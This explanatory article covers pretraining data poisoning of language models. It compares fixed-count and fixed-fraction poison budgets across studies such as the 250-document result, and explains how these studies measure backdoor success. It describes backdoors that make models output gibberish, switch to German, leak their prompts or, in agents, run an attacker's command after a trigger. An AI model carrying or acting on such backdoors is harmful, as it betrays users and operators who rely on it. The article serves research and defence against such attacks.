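# Fixed-count and fixed-fraction poisoning in language model pretraining

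## How a poisoning budget is measured

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker gets text they wrote into a machine learning model's training data, and the model learns from it a behaviour that its developer did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because developers train them mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The poisoning budget is the amount of text the attacker gets into the training data. Researchers state it either as a share of all the training text (a fixed fraction) or as a number of documents (a fixed count). Most earlier work used the fraction, but interest in the count grew after Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes.

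### Tokens, documents and gradient steps

A language model has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and uses them to compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts at about 0.75 English words per token. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, the corpus, and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure does not separately check whether the text is true or well intended. If a pattern in the text helps to predict the next token, training pushes the model towards it, whoever put it there.

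A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, an encyclopedia article or a file of code. The training program packs documents into sequences of fixed length and processes many sequences together as a batch. It averages the corrections from the whole batch and then changes the parameters once, which is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly documented models, for some of their experiments. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

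A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read that much text, and several corpora in Epoch AI's database, at 15 to 18 trillion tokens, are 50 to 60 times larger. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters to remove duplicates and pages that look like rubbish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that checking single documents by hand is "virtually impossible" at this size, whereas developers often verify and curate by hand the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Mistakes in the pretraining corpus are also harder to undo, since the remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026).

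### What poisoned documents teach

A poisoned document is a training text that an attacker wrote to teach the model a chosen behaviour. Everything else in the corpus counts as clean data, even if it is false or abusive.

Most of the experiments concern backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular piece of input, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a rare phrase that ordinary users never type, so a developer who tests the model on ordinary prompts can miss the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the poisoned behaviour appears. A model that misbehaves on every prompt would have a perfect ASR, so Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts that contain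 a similar but wrong trigger. A model with a high ASR and a low near-trigger accuracy has learned something broader than the attacker intended, perhaps to react to any odd phrase.

Some targeted poisoning needs no trigger. In belief manipulation, the attacker tries to shift what the model tells every user who asks about a topic, such as which of two products is better. Zhang and colleagues test this alongside three kinds of backdoor. In all four attacks, the attacker wants a specific behaviour and has no interest in making the model worse at anything else.

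The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy-degrading poisoning from backdoor attacks: flipping the labels on training examples lowers a model's overall performance, whereas a backdoor attack leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact. For language models, the natural measure of overall performance is perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under the model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) train pairs of models that differ only in whether part of the training text is corrupt, and measure the proportional rise in perplexity on clean text. They say they use larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies do because they want to see overall degradation. A budget far too small to affect a model's general quality may be enough for a backdoor, so a figure from one kind of experiment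 is a poor guide to the other.

### Converting one budget into the other

Suppose that an attacker plants k poisoned documents with an average length of L tokens, and that the model trains on T tokens in total. The poisoned fraction f is then

f = kL / T

and, the other way round, k = fT / L. A fixed-fraction budget holds f constant, so the number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus. A fixed-count budget holds k constant, and the fraction shrinks as the corpus grows. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues the average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of one of 260 billion.

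If poison makes up 0.1% of a corpus like Pythia's and is scattered at random, each batch contains about 2,100 poisoned tokens, or roughly one of its 1,024 sequences, so poison affects every gradient step. With a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, only about one batch in 570 contains any poison. If the training run is twice as long, the fixed-fraction budget doubles too, and each batch still contains about one poisoned sequence. The fixed count doesn't grow, so only about one batch in 1,140 contains poison.

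Two details of the formula cause confusion. The first is L, because a count of documents does not specify their length. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes in its account of the work that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page bigger. The count does not establish whether one very long page has as much effect as many short ones. The second detail is k, which refers to documents used in training, and a developer may train on only part of what is available. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew 100 billion tokens from an open corpus called Dolma, about 5% of the whole. Random sampling leaves the poisoned fraction unchanged on average but removes about 95% of the poisoned documents, so the full corpus would need about 5,000 of them for 250 to reach training.

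### The Chinchilla ratio

The choice between a fixed count and a fixed fraction hardly matters when models train on the same amount of text, because a fixed fraction is then also a fixed number of tokens. Around 2020 to 2022, models did train on nearly the same amount. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 0.1% was about 300 million tokens for either model.

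The practice changed after Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer should divide a given amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that both should increase in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes roughly 6NT arithmetic operations. With T = 20N, this becomes 120N², so four times the computation is enough to train a model twice as large on twice the text. By this formula, the 5.76 × 10²³ operations used for Gopher should have gone into a model of about 69 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they measured. Researchers have since called a model "Chinchilla-optimal"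 if it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Critics have pointed to wide confidence intervals in the original analysis and to disagreements between its three estimation methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the study's parameter counts were ambiguous, and that some model sizes differed by up to 15.2% depending on how the counts were interpreted. The optimal ratio stayed close to 20 under every interpretation.

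The Chinchilla ratio is much less reliable as a description of current practice. Developers train small models far beyond it because a small model is cheap to run once training is over, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's figures include 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. For a given model size, experiments at the Chinchilla ratio therefore mix their poisoned documents with less clean text than many released models have seen. At Llama 3's ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters would train on about 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 260 billion.

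Either way, the corpus grows with the model, so the gap between the fixed-count and fixed-fraction budgets widens. The table assumes that every document is 1,680 tokens long. The first two rows are corpora from the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The last two only convert units and are not based on any poisoning experiment.

| Model size and training text | 0.1% of the tokens | The same in documents | 250 documents as a share |
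|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.4 billion | about 833,000 | 0.00003% |
| Llama 3-70B, 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | about 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

### Why earlier work used percentages

Part of the reason is theoretical. Statisticians commonly describe contaminated data as a mixture, in which each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the attacker's with probability ε. Halder and colleagues start from the same description. Training then minimises (1 − ε) times the average loss on clean text plus ε times the average loss on poisoned text, where loss means prediction error. This expression includes the poisoned fraction, ε, but not the size of the corpus.

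The mixture also gives an exact form to dilution, the weakening of a poisoned behaviour as clean data grows. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and the clean solution is a well-behaved minimum, poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the poisoned fraction ε and damages performance on clean text in proportion to ε². An attacker who keeps k fixed while the corpus grows tenfold would then do a hundredth of the damage. In the models they trained, damage still rises with ε, but as a different power that varies with model size and training length. A percentage is therefore a sensible unit for poisoning that degrades accuracy. The argument concerns average performance on clean text, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

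Percentages also suited how researchers estimated an attacker's reach. Zhang and colleagues defend their budget of 0.1% with a calculation about Wikipedia. An earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could alter roughly 0.27% of that data. Such shares depend heavily on the corpus and the unit of measurement. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus.

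The conclusion about large models was more an extrapolation than a finding, because an experiment in which 0.1% suffices at one corpus size does not show that 0.1% is necessary at another. If the required fraction did stay the same, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs would grow in proportion to the corpus, from about 7,100 to about 155,000 in the first two rows of the table, and into the millions for models in commercial use. Larger models would then be safer simply because they train on more text. Anthropic calls percentage budgets unrealistic for this reason, since they lead to experiments with volumes of poison that would probably never exist. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, so they might need fewer poisoned documents rather than more.

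### The assumed attacker

Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker that much of this literature assumes. The attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining corpus, up to the budget. These documents land at random positions in the training order, so the attacker cannot save them for the last days of training, when little clean text would follow. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and has no control over post-training. Souly and colleagues state the budget as a number of examples and add that the attacker wants to stay covert. The attack should have a high success rate when the trigger is present, and the model should behave normally and lose no capabilities when it is absent. Their smaller experiments also vary the placement of the poison, which the attacker cannot control, to see whether it matters.

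The fixed-fraction form is still used. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, limit their attacker to 0.1% of the corpus, again at random positions, and withhold even more information, including the mixture of clean data and all details of how the developer will deploy the model. In both versions, the budget covers documents already in the corpus and leaves aside how the attacker gets them there.

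For a given attacker and behaviour, the smallest number of poisoned documents needed for an attack to succeed rises in proportion to T if success depends on their fraction of the corpus, and stays constant if it depends on their count. Intermediate cases are also possible. If the requirement grew with the square root of the corpus, an attacker would need between four and five times as many documents at 260 billion tokens as at 12 billion. To measure how the requirement changes with the amount of clean text, experiments also have to vary the corpus for a single model size. Model and corpus grow together under the Chinchilla ratio, so the faster learning of a larger model could otherwise hide the effect of dilution.

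## Gibberish output as a test of whether poisoning worked

To test whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, researchers must train many models and score them all the same way. Much of the work on pretraining therefore uses a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack because the model gives no useful answer while the trigger is in its input. Souly and colleagues adopted the same objective for their largest experiments.

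Gibberish output might be useful to an attacker. Some chatbots search for web pages and add the text they find to their input before answering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages, so that such a chatbot produces nonsense whenever it retrieves them. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish mainly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic says that the objective is clear and measurable, and that researchers can test for it directly on a pretrained model, without fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples).

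### Why jailbreak backdoors are hard to measure

A jailbreak backdoor, which makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, would worry developers far more than one that produces gibberish. But a model still in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. It continues whatever text it receives, and if that text asks for something dangerous, a harmful answer is a plausible continuation. Souly and colleagues point out that this behaviour is expected before safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse. A poisoned model and a clean one may both give harmful answers, with or without the trigger, so comparing them does not show whether the poisoning worked.

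To test a jailbreak backdoor, an experimenter would have to finish pretraining, teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and then compare its answers with and without the trigger. Repeating this for every model size and amount of poison would be expensive. Each run would also produce only one measurement, at the end, but the interesting question is often how many poisoned documents the model had seen when the backdoor appeared.

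A negative result would be ambiguous as well, since the model may never have learned the backdoor or safety training may have removed it. When Zhang and colleagues tested their jailbreak backdoor after post-training, an automatic classifier of unsafe responses showed no consistent effect. Yet the triggered responses were often incoherent, so the poison had evidently changed the model in some way. Backdoors that insert security flaws into code raise a similar problem. Anthropic notes that researchers can measure them reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

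A pretrained model rarely produces gibberish unprompted, so this behavior can be tested without post-training the model first. Souly and colleagues could therefore test the 72 models they trained for these experiments at regular intervals throughout pretraining. Post-training every intermediate version would have taken much more work.

### Perplexity from token probabilities

Reading thousands of responses by hand is impractical, so both groups use perplexity as an automatic measure of gibberish. Suppose that a response has n tokens, and that the model doing the scoring assigns them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the text before it. Then

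perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. It also equals the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is each token's probability. That average is the loss that pretraining reduces. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model were choosing among 50 equally likely options at each step.

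The table gives three invented responses of four tokens each.

| Response | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.1 | 10⁻² | 3.2 |
| Fluent, with one very unlikely word | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.0001 | 10⁻⁵ | 17.8 |
| Gibberish | 0.01, 0.002, 0.005, 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 316 |

A single strange word noticeably raises the perplexity of a response this short, but it would hardly change that of a response several hundred tokens long. A response has to be improbable almost throughout to reach a perplexity in the hundreds.

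Halder and colleagues compute perplexity on clean text, where a rise is a sign of general damage. The gibberish test instead measures the perplexity of text generated by the poisoned model, and high perplexity after the trigger means the attack worked.

### Two definitions of success

Souly and colleagues start with the openings of 300 texts kept out of training. The model continues each opening twice, once with the trigger added at the end and once without it, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities (a "temperature" of 1). They compute the average perplexity per token for each set of continuations and subtract the untriggered average from the triggered one. They count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text is visibly degraded at that level. The cut-off is a judgement about text quality, but its exact position made little difference to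 their main result because the successful attacks ended with increases above 200.

Zhang and colleagues test finished chatbots, because their poisoned documents taught the model to give gibberish replies in a conversation. They add the trigger to ordinary instructions and measure the perplexity of each response under a separate judge model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A response counts as gibberish if its perplexity exceeds 100, which means, loosely, that the judge gave its average token a probability below 1%. They then compare the share of gibberish responses with the share from an unpoisoned model given the same prompts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combined many separate experiments in one pretraining run, used the same measure and judge.

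The two definitions measure different things. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate, which is how often the backdoor works. An average rise in perplexity doesn't show this, because the average would rise by 50 whether every response rose by 50 or a tenth of them rose by 500 and the rest stayed the same. Perplexity also depends on which model scores the text. Souly and colleagues do not name a separate scoring model in describing their method, and Anthropic's account refers only to the likelihood of each token in the model's output. If the poisoned model scores its own text, a high perplexity means that its predictions are spread thinly over many possible tokens, whereas a separate scoring model would measure how unlikely the text is under a normal model. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 100 under one model may not be equivalent to 100 under another.

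Subtracting untriggered perplexity from triggered perplexity makes models of different sizes easier to compare. In Anthropic's charts, untriggered perplexity is about 25 to 50 for models with 600 million parameters and under about 30 for those with 7 and 13 billion, so the smallest models would reach a fixed cut-off a little more easily.

However, the subtraction doesn't correct for everything. For the 600-million-parameter models, triggered perplexity starts at about 200 to 350, when the model has trained on few poisoned documents. It then falls to between 50 and 100 and climbs again only if the model trains on enough of them. Perhaps any unfamiliar string disrupts the output of a model that has barely begun training. One early reading above 50 is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The later climb is much better evidence, especially as it never appeared in the runs with only 100 poisoned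 documents. Testing a clean model with the same trigger, as Zhang and colleagues did, separates the effect of the poison from that of the string itself.

### Endless output

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of uselessness. A model that repeats one word for several pages is useless, but its output has low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. Attackers try to produce this kind of output in another attack that is also called denial of service. In computer security, the term usually means overloading a system until other people can't use it, and a language model that keeps writing uses up computing time.

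*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures the success of poisoning by the length of the output. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's public service on ten examples, one of them poisoned. When asked to repeat something, both models wrote until they reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Versions fine-tuned on ten clean examples averaged 489 and 584 tokens on the same requests. The poisoned models showed almost no change in the quality of their ordinary answers.

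*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this attack as a threat to service availability. A gibberish backdoor does not have that effect, since a nonsensical answer costs the operator about as much as a sensible one of the same length. We also can't infer how many poisoned examples pretraining would require from the single one used here, because it made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data and the models trained on that data five times.

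### Switching from English to German

The fixed-count result would be of limited interest if it held only for gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also tried poisoning a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Models seldom switch languages unprompted during pretraining, so, as with gibberish, they could test for the behavior without fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues describe gibberish as a collapse of the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. They describe the change of language as a targeted shift in that distribution. The model can produce gibberish by ignoring the earlier text and spreading probability over much of the vocabulary. It can continue in German only by moving probability from English words to German ones that fit the topic, the sentence so far and German grammar.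 They also describe other backdoors as collapse, such as repeating the user's prompt or always producing the same hostile sentence. They class backdoors that produce flawed code or alter the model's beliefs as more complex.

Perplexity would be a poor test here, because fluent German can be as predictable as fluent English to a model that has learned both. The experimenters count changes of language instead. A switch to German after the trigger raises the attack success rate. A switch without the trigger lowers clean accuracy, and a switch after a similar phrase lowers near-trigger accuracy. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

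If a model is given 100 prompts of each kind and switches to German on 96 triggered prompts, 1 ordinary prompt and 30 prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger, it scores 0.96 on triggered prompts, 0.99 on clean accuracy and 0.70 on near-trigger accuracy. The first two scores are almost perfect, but the third shows that the model often reacts to the wrong phrase. A milder version occurred in one of the Pythia experiments, where poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but left clean accuracy intact. The gibberish tests described above compare only triggered and untriggered prompts, so they don't measure how precisely a model has learned its trigger.

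Language switching also makes models easier to compare, because whether a text has changed from English to German is fairly objective and depends little on how capable the model is. A more capable model might score higher on harmfulness simply because it writes more detailed answers, even if it had learned the backdoor no more thoroughly. Still, German output is a modest step up from gibberish, because the model applies one rule to any text and already knows how to write German from its clean data.

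### How far a gibberish score can be trusted

Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model has to learn only a single association and its output need not fit the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call it their most potent attack, so they used it to look for the smallest poisoning budget that would work. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe request. Anthropic likewise says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

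A document count obtained by testing for gibberish is therefore established only for gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning a more plausible threat but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

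Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that a more useful behaviour can score differently from gibberish output. Their backdoor makes an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands, run a command chosen by the attacker. The attack success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught the model the agent's format, so a test during pretraining would have missed most of the effect.

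With 2,500 poisoned documents, the fewest Hu and colleagues tried, the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced it. This was a single training run, and the backdoor had to survive all of post-training, so comparing this result with the 250 documents for gibberish doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the command is to implant. The difference is still reason enough not to assume that a document count for one behaviour applies to the other.

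Gibberish is easy to score because it has very high perplexity, which may also make the poisoned documents easy to find. Some developers filter out such text, and Zhang and colleagues accept that these filters may detect denial-of-service documents. They expect most filters to miss documents that teach a model to repeat its prompt or favour a product, because these are written in ordinary English.

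## Experiments with a fixed fraction of poisoned text

Zhang and colleagues used the gibberish test in October 2024, in what they describe as the first study of poisoning during pretraining. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2025. Earlier researchers had mostly poisoned post-training data, because pretraining a large model is expensive. Some had simulated pretraining poisoning by fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned text, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that a model trained from scratch might learn quite differently.

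### One corpus for five model sizes

Zhang and colleagues used the public OLMo training code to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. They then post-trained each model on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and the second was direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

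Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents looked like chatbot conversations, but in different formats from the one the finished models would use. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for four objectives: gibberish output, jailbreaking, belief manipulation and "context extraction", in which the model repeats its prompt after a trigger. An attacker could use context extraction to steal private instructions or data that a company had put in the prompt. An attack counted as persistent if the finished chatbot still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

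They estimated that all the experiments together took about 1.75 × 10²³ operations, roughly 30% of the computation used for Gopher. They planned to release 105 saved models, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. This suggests that they did only one training run for each setting and size, with no repeats to measure chance variation.

### Results at 0.1%

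Of the four attacks, all but jailbreaking persisted. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. After post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they produced it no more often than unpoisoned models did. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks.

For context extraction, Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, which is roughly the share of the prompt that leaked. They found the longest series of tokens that appeared in the same order in both the prompt and the response, and divided its length by the length of the prompt. Since a real attacker could try several times, they took the highest score from up to ten responses. For comparison, they gave unpoisoned models a handwritten request designed to make them reveal their prompts.

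The handwritten request worked better than the backdoor on the 604-million-parameter model, but the backdoor worked better on the larger models. The backdoor's advantage also grew as the attacker sampled more responses. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they pick up malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. The conference version is more cautious and points to the larger models being better at following instructions.

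Which explanation is right affects how much poison an attacker needs. If larger models learn the trigger more readily, they may need less poison. But if a small model learns the trigger well and is just bad at copying a long prompt, more poison might do little to help. The leakage score combines both abilities, so it can't show which one improved with size.

### Lowering the rate

The gibberish attack worked so well at 0.1% that less poison would clearly have been enough. To find the minimum, Zhang and colleagues trained all five sizes again at three lower rates. They did this only for gibberish because of the cost, so the minimum for the other attacks remained unknown.

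| Share of the corpus | Poisoned tokens | Gibberish after the trigger, in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | on up to 100% of prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | similar to 0.1% at every size |
| 0.001% | 1 million | clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | no clear effect |

Cutting the original attack from 100 million tokens to 10 million made almost no difference. The attack became clearly effective somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, but the sweep can't locate the point more precisely because the poisoning rates tested were a factor of ten apart. The sweep also measures how much poison is needed for a backdoor to be visible after post-training.

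The poisoned conversations were short. If they averaged 200 tokens, a million tokens would make about 5,000 documents. Document length varies widely between studies. The 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest budget contained only about a fifth more text than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used.

### Count and fraction changed together

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so whenever they reduced the fraction of poisoned text tenfold, they also reduced the number of poisoned documents tenfold. Because of this confounding, the sweep can't show which of the two determines whether the attack succeeds. An attacker may need to poison about 0.001% of the training data, or may need about a million poisoned tokens, however much clean text surrounds them. Both explanations fit the results at all five model sizes and all four poisoning rates.

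The fixed-count and fixed-fraction assumptions make very different predictions for other corpora. The table assumes that a corpus of 100 billion tokens requires a million poisoned tokens, since this was the smallest amount that clearly worked. The other rows are extrapolations.

| Corpus | Poison needed if the fraction matters | Poison needed if the amount matters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 tokens | 1 million tokens (0.0083%) |
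| 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens (0.001%) |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 1 million tokens (0.00038%) |
| 2 trillion tokens, about a full OLMo run | 20 million tokens | 1 million tokens (0.00005%) |

The predictions agree only in the row for the setting that Zhang and colleagues tested. For a full OLMo run, the predictions differ by a factor of 20.

Testing models partway through training could separate the explanations with less compute than training the same model on corpora of different sizes. A tenth of the way through the run with 0.01% poison, a model has seen about 1 million poisoned tokens among 10 billion tokens. At the end of the run with 0.001%, a model of the same size has also seen 1 million poisoned tokens, but among 100 billion. If the two models reacted similarly to the trigger, the amount of poison would be the better explanation. If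 the backdoor were much weaker in the model trained on 100 billion tokens, that would be evidence of dilution.

The comparison would be imperfect, because the model from the shorter run would also be less well trained in general. Zhang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison with their results, since they evaluated only finished chatbots. They ask other researchers to study how training length affects an attack.

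### Larger models had less training for their size

Using one corpus for every model also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues say they roughly followed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but only the two largest models came close to it. The table below also gives each unpoisoned model's average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks before post-training.

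| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 604 million | 166 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 49% |
| 2 billion | 50 | 50% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 14 | 51% |

At exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model would have trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 140 billion, so a 0.1% budget would have given them 12 million and 140 million poisoned tokens, respectively. In the actual experiment, both models trained on 100 million poisoned tokens.

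Training models of different sizes on the same text helps isolate the effect of extra parameters. It is less useful for predicting what happens as developers build larger models, since they usually train those on more text. Souly and colleagues criticise the design for this reason. Extra clean text might weaken a backdoor, but the largest models in this experiment were not trained on any extra text.

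The models also differed little in ability. The largest had nearly twelve times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only four percentage points higher. It scored below the original 1-billion-parameter OLMo, which reached 56% after training on the full dataset. The original 7-billion-parameter OLMo reached 63%. Except for context extraction, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability, which they suggest may be due to incomplete training.

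A simpler explanation for the gibberish results at 0.1% is that the budget was about 100 times the smallest amount that clearly worked, and the success rate could not rise above 100%. Even if larger models learned the backdoor from far fewer documents, they would score about the same as smaller ones at this rate. The results at 0.001% are more informative about the effect of model size, but each model apparently had only one run, so small differences could be due to chance.

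### Fixed fractions in other pretraining studies

Other researchers have stated their poisoning budgets as fractions of the pretraining data. *Winter Soldier* reports that poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the training text. The secret was meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether a developer had trained on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested whether poisoning shifted models' preferences at fractions of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, using models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

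Hu and colleagues came closest to the original design in their main experiments. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from about 167 to 25. Unlike in the gibberish experiments, the attack success rate rose steeply with model size. At 0.1% poison, with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the finished agents produced the attacker's command on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, again with 32 attempts per prompt.

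All three models trained on the same amount of text, and even the largest exceeded the Chinchilla ratio, so undertraining is unlikely to have distorted the trend much. The extra parameters are the most likely cause. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. But these models also train on far more clean text, and the comparison didn't test the effect of that because the corpus stayed the same.

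Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for their 4-billion-parameter model, using a rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert. The success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. The gibberish attack had still been close to full strength at 0.01%, with the same 10 million poisoned tokens, although the models and their post-training also differed. The number and fraction of poisoned tokens again fell together, so this experiment can't show which caused the decline.

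Results also varied considerably between repeated runs. The 20.0% came from one training run, while three runs with the same settings averaged 10.5%. The 1.4% at the lowest rate, 0.0005%, was slightly higher than the result with 20 times as much poison, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

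## Experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published an experiment that varied the number of poisoned documents independently of the amount of clean text. They gave small and large models the same number of poisoned documents but trained the large ones on far more clean text. If an attack needed a fixed share of the corpus, just enough poisoned documents for the smallest model would be far too few for the largest.

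### Eight corpora and three budgets

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, for eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every version three times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as the model's initial parameters. This produced 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models, all poisoned to produce gibberish after a trigger.

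The 72 runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations by the 6NT rule, somewhat more than all the experiments of Zhang and colleagues combined. The nine runs with the largest model account for nearly three quarters of that. The amount of compute required probably explains why only the small models were also trained on shorter and longer corpora.

The table gives the poisoned share of the training tokens in each combination, at the average length of 1,680 tokens per document.

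| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (succeeded) | 500 documents (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.014% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.00070% | 0.0018% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% | 0.0042% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
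| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

The attack failed in every row with 100 poisoned documents and worked in every row with 250 or 500. In the models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. Souly and colleagues count an increase of 50 as success.

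These results don't fit a single minimum share of poisoned training data that an attack needs to succeed. The attack failed on the smallest model with the smallest corpus when 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the training data. It worked on the largest model when 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016%, about a seventeenth of that share.

The same reversal occurs within a single model size, so it can't be explained just by larger models needing less poison. Among the 600-million-parameter models, the attack failed at 0.0028% poison (100 documents in 6 billion tokens) and worked at 0.0018% (250 documents in 24 billion). Among the 2-billion-parameter models, it failed at 0.00084% and worked at 0.00053%. In both cases, the model with the larger share of poison had seen fewer poisoned documents.

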